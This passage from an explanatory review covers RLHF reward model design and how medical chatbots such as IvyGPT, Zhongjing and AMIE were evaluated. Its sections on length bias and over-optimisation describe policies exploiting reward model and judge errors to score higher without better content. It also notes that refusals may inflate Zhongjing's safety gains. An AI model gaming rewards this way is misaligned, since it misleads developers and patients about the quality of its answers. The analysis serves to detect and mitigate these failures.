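Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among replies and $p$ is the share of replies relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to determine how the policy should change.

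If $p$ is 1%, for example, 5,000 comparisons can support a KL divergence of about 4.6, and 500,000 can support about 9.2. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 41%. A specialist developer with little data should keep the policy close to its starting point, but the disadvantage is limited because the benefit of more data grows slowly.

The proof treats each reply's quality as an independent random draw, so comparing two replies gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models depend on generalising between similar replies. Even so, the square-root-of-logarithm pattern explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments again used a large reward model in place of people, so they measure how well a small model can substitute for a larger one and can't detect errors that the two share.

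### Why an accurate reward model may train poorly

A reward model's pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes four replies equally often, with true qualities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so it orders all six pairs correctly. Another scores them 2, 3, 1 and 0, so it gets one pair wrong, for an accuracy of 83%.

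The average quality before training is 1.5. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under the perfectly accurate model reaches 1.75, because that model's scores are too close together to outweigh the penalty. The less accurate model brings the average to 2.0. Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100 would solve the problem here, but with a real reward model it would also magnify any noise in those small differences.

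*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the policy's replies all get similar rewards, the objective is nearly flat, and both the reward and the true quality rise slowly during training. A less accurate reward model can therefore be more useful if it spreads the scores out more. The spread also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one dialogue system may be a poor choice for another.

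A reward model that has only learned to recognise authors, as ChiMed-GPT's first version probably had, could fail in the same way. During training, a single policy writes all the replies that the reward model scores, so these replies would get similar scores and the policy would have little to learn from.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that training with moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than training with the most accurate ones, whether the reward models scored relevance, factuality or completeness. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. For each criterion, they used many saved versions of the reward model, with accuracies across the three criteria ranging from below 50% to 77%.

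For both relevance and completeness, the best reward model gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one. This fits the theory about variance, but the pattern was reversed for factuality. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Other reward models, which were only 70–78% accurate, scored the finished policies, so a policy could win by exploiting their errors. The comparison also included many moderately accurate models but very few highly accurate ones, and the best result from a larger group can be higher by chance. A developer shouldn't make a reward model less accurate on purpose, but it makes sense to test several good ones by training a policy with each.

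### Matching the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict how useful they are for best-of-N sampling. The researchers drew 16 replies per prompt from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and used each of 113 reward models to pick one. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies on seven other tests. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality was the best predictor.

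In reinforcement learning, by contrast, extra reward model accuracy made little difference above a fairly low threshold. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same checkpoint, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine general tests, against 17 reward models. The best PPO run beat the 60.3 scored by a version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO on the same preference data. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to roughly the DPO result.

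The researchers used the best saved version of each run, which hides any decline later in training. The reward models might have looked less alike if every run had continued for the same number of steps.

Some reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu model. Results were also worse when a reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, but the mismatch in starting model had the strongest effect, and that effect persisted when the researchers changed the KL penalty.

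The two starting models are closely related because both come from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated, so their experiments don't cover pairs of less closely related models.

It isn't clear why a shared lineage helps. The mismatched reward models could still pick good replies in best-of-N sampling, so they could rank what the policy normally writes. The problem seems to begin when training moves the policy towards replies it rarely wrote before.

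This gives medical developers another reason to start the reward model from the fine-tuned dialogue model. HuatuoGPT's and IvyGPT's developers did so hoping the reward model would generalise better, and it may also match the policy better as a result. AMIE's policy and reward model also share a starting point, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Zhongjing's reward model starts one training stage earlier, and it is unknown whether that is close enough to the policy.

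Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model. A downloaded model may still work well for filtering replies or best-of-N sampling.

### What the medical systems showed

All four of the main medical systems report good results, but only some of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning.

| System | Main evaluation | Judge | Comparison with and without reinforcement learning |
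|---|---|---|---|
| IvyGPT | Similarity to doctors' answers on 100 queries | A formula | Reply length only |
| HuatuoGPT | 100 single questions and 50 consultations | Physicians | Example replies |
| Zhongjing | Safety, professionalism and fluency | Experts for safety, GPT-4 for the rest | Yes, on all three and on length |
| AMIE | 100 patient scenarios with three visits each | Specialists and patient actors | None in the trial |

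**IvyGPT.** Wang and colleagues measured how similar each model's answers were to real doctors' answers, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. IvyGPT scored 93.58, ChatGPT 89.13 and the best of four other Chinese medical models 84.51. Wang and colleagues report no score for IvyGPT before reinforcement learning. Its fine-tuning data already included real doctor-patient conversations, which could explain much of the similarity.

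The measure is also a poor test of medical quality. "Take it with warfarin" and "don't take it with warfarin" share nearly all their words, so they would score as very similar. Length can also distort the result. A whole answer is usually represented by the average of its word vectors, and averaging over more words cancels out more of what distinguishes each one. If the variance between words were 20 times the squared length of the average vector that all medical answers share, a 50-word answer would score about 77 against an unrelated 100-word answer from a doctor, and a 271-word answer would score about 88. The other numbers are invented, but 271 words is the average length of IvyGPT's replies, which Wang and colleagues say is longer than those of other Chinese medical models.

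The IvyGPT paper reports that replies grew longer after reinforcement learning and treats this as a sign of richer content. But context in that stage was limited to 256 tokens, which is too short for a typical IvyGPT reply, so the reward model may have scored many replies without seeing the end.

**HuatuoGPT.** Physicians preferred HuatuoGPT to two earlier Chinese medical models on at least 98% of single-turn questions, and its results against ChatGPT were close to even. It won only 10.5% of comparisons with GPT-4. Each physician judged only one pairing of models, so agreement between physicians can't be measured. The only evidence about reinforcement learning is the change in follow-up questions, which the paper shows only through example replies. Counting questions across the 50 test consultations would have been an easy check of whether the change held generally.

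*Zhongjing* has the best evidence of the four, because it compares the system with and without RLHF on the same test conversations. RLHF improved safety and response length more than professionalism and fluency. Human experts judged safety, so that gain doesn't depend on an AI judge's preferences, although the experts could consult GPT-4's verdicts. The test included 200 questions designed to provoke unsafe or unethical answers, so part of the safety gain may come from refusing to answer them. The training encouraged refusals by rewriting some replies as "I don't know". Refusing is often right, but it is little evidence that the system gives safer advice to ordinary patients. Even after RLHF, Zhongjing was behind ChatGPT on safety.

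AMIE's reinforcement learning stage used about 13,000 simulated dialogue prompts and 191 exam questions. In the trial described in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, specialists rated AMIE's plan as appropriate after 88% of first visits, compared with 74% for primary care physicians. A separate part of the system, which reads clinical guidelines, writes those plans. Reinforcement learning trained the part that talks to patients, which also drafts and revises each reply before sending it. The trial compared the finished system only with physicians, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the plans or the conversation.

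### Length as a confound

IvyGPT and Zhongjing both report longer replies and count them as an improvement. They may be right, since a good answer to a worried patient needs room for warning signs and a question or two. But a reward model can also learn to score longer replies higher regardless of their content. Zhongjing's criteria encourage this because they tell raters to mark down replies that are "overly brief".

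A weak preference is enough to change a policy. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 for every 100 words. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would prefer a reply that is 100 words longer 51% of the time, which no accuracy test would notice. If the fine-tuned model's replies average 150 words with a standard deviation of 50, and their lengths follow a normal distribution, the best policy shifts the average by

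$$\frac{0.0005 \times 50^2}{\beta}$$

That is 25 words when $\beta$ is 0.05 and 125 words when it is 0.01.

Answer length also affects the evaluation. GPT-4 judged Zhongjing's professionalism and fluency, and the AMIE paper acknowledges that AI judges tend to favour long answers. If the reward model and the judge share this bias, the policy can get higher scores from both by writing longer answers, even if the medical content stays the same.

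One control is to compare only replies of similar length. Another is to estimate how much length affects the judge's choices and subtract it:

$$P(\text{trained system wins}) = \sigma(c + k\,\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $c$ measures the preference that remains when the lengths are equal. Suppose the trained system's replies are all 100 words longer, it wins 60% of comparisons, and $k$ is 0.003 per word. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405, and length accounts for 0.3 of that, so at equal length the system would win about 53% of the time. A developer can estimate $k$ only if the difference in length varies across comparisons. If replies are longer because they contain something useful, the correction may remove some real benefit.

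A simpler control is to prompt the fine-tuned model to write longer replies, then have physicians compare them with those of the trained policy. If the two do equally well, the developer could have skipped reinforcement learning. None of the medical papers describes such a test.

### Remedies

**Length control.** A developer can balance the lengths of preferred and rejected replies before training the reward model, which helped Franzone and colleagues in the legal domain, or subtract a penalty for length during training. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods tested the second approach and found that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse. It also found that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Controlling length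 is worthwhile, but the policy can still learn other shortcuts.

As the policy changes, its replies resemble those in the original preference pairs less and less. Raters can judge a sample of the new replies, and the developer can retrain the reward model on these ratings before continuing. In the cough example, a physician who saw the system repeatedly suggest honey would score those replies lower, and the error would shrink. Gao and colleagues found that new comparisons help while repeated training on old ones doesn't, which indirectly supports this approach, but their extra comparisons came from the starting policy. The four medical papers each describe only one round of ratings, so they don't show how much a second would help.

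**Ensembles.** Reward models trained with different random seeds or data will make somewhat different mistakes. The developer can average the scores of several models, or subtract a multiple of their standard deviation from that average so that the policy gains little from replies on which the models disagree. Suppose three reward models score reply B at 0.1 above A, 0.3 below it and 0.4 below it. The average is 0.2 below, the correct value, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the share of B falls from 65% to 0.5%. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. However, an ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Reward models with the same backbone and the same raters are likely to share many, including an inherited preference for certain values or a bias towards long replies.

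**Expert review.** Experts can improve the training signal before reinforcement learning begins, as the rechecked labels for RoleRM and the physician-edited rubrics in *ClinAlign* suggest. They can also help decide when to stop training. A developer can save the policy at several KL distances and have physicians compare each saved version with the fine-tuned model, without knowing which is which. If the physicians' preference for the saved versions starts to fall while the reward keeps rising, training has gone too far.

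The reviewers need to make about 400 comparisons before a 55% preference is two standard errors away from an even split. They should also check replies against a reference for specific errors, because mistakes are harder to spot when the policy has learned to sound convincing.
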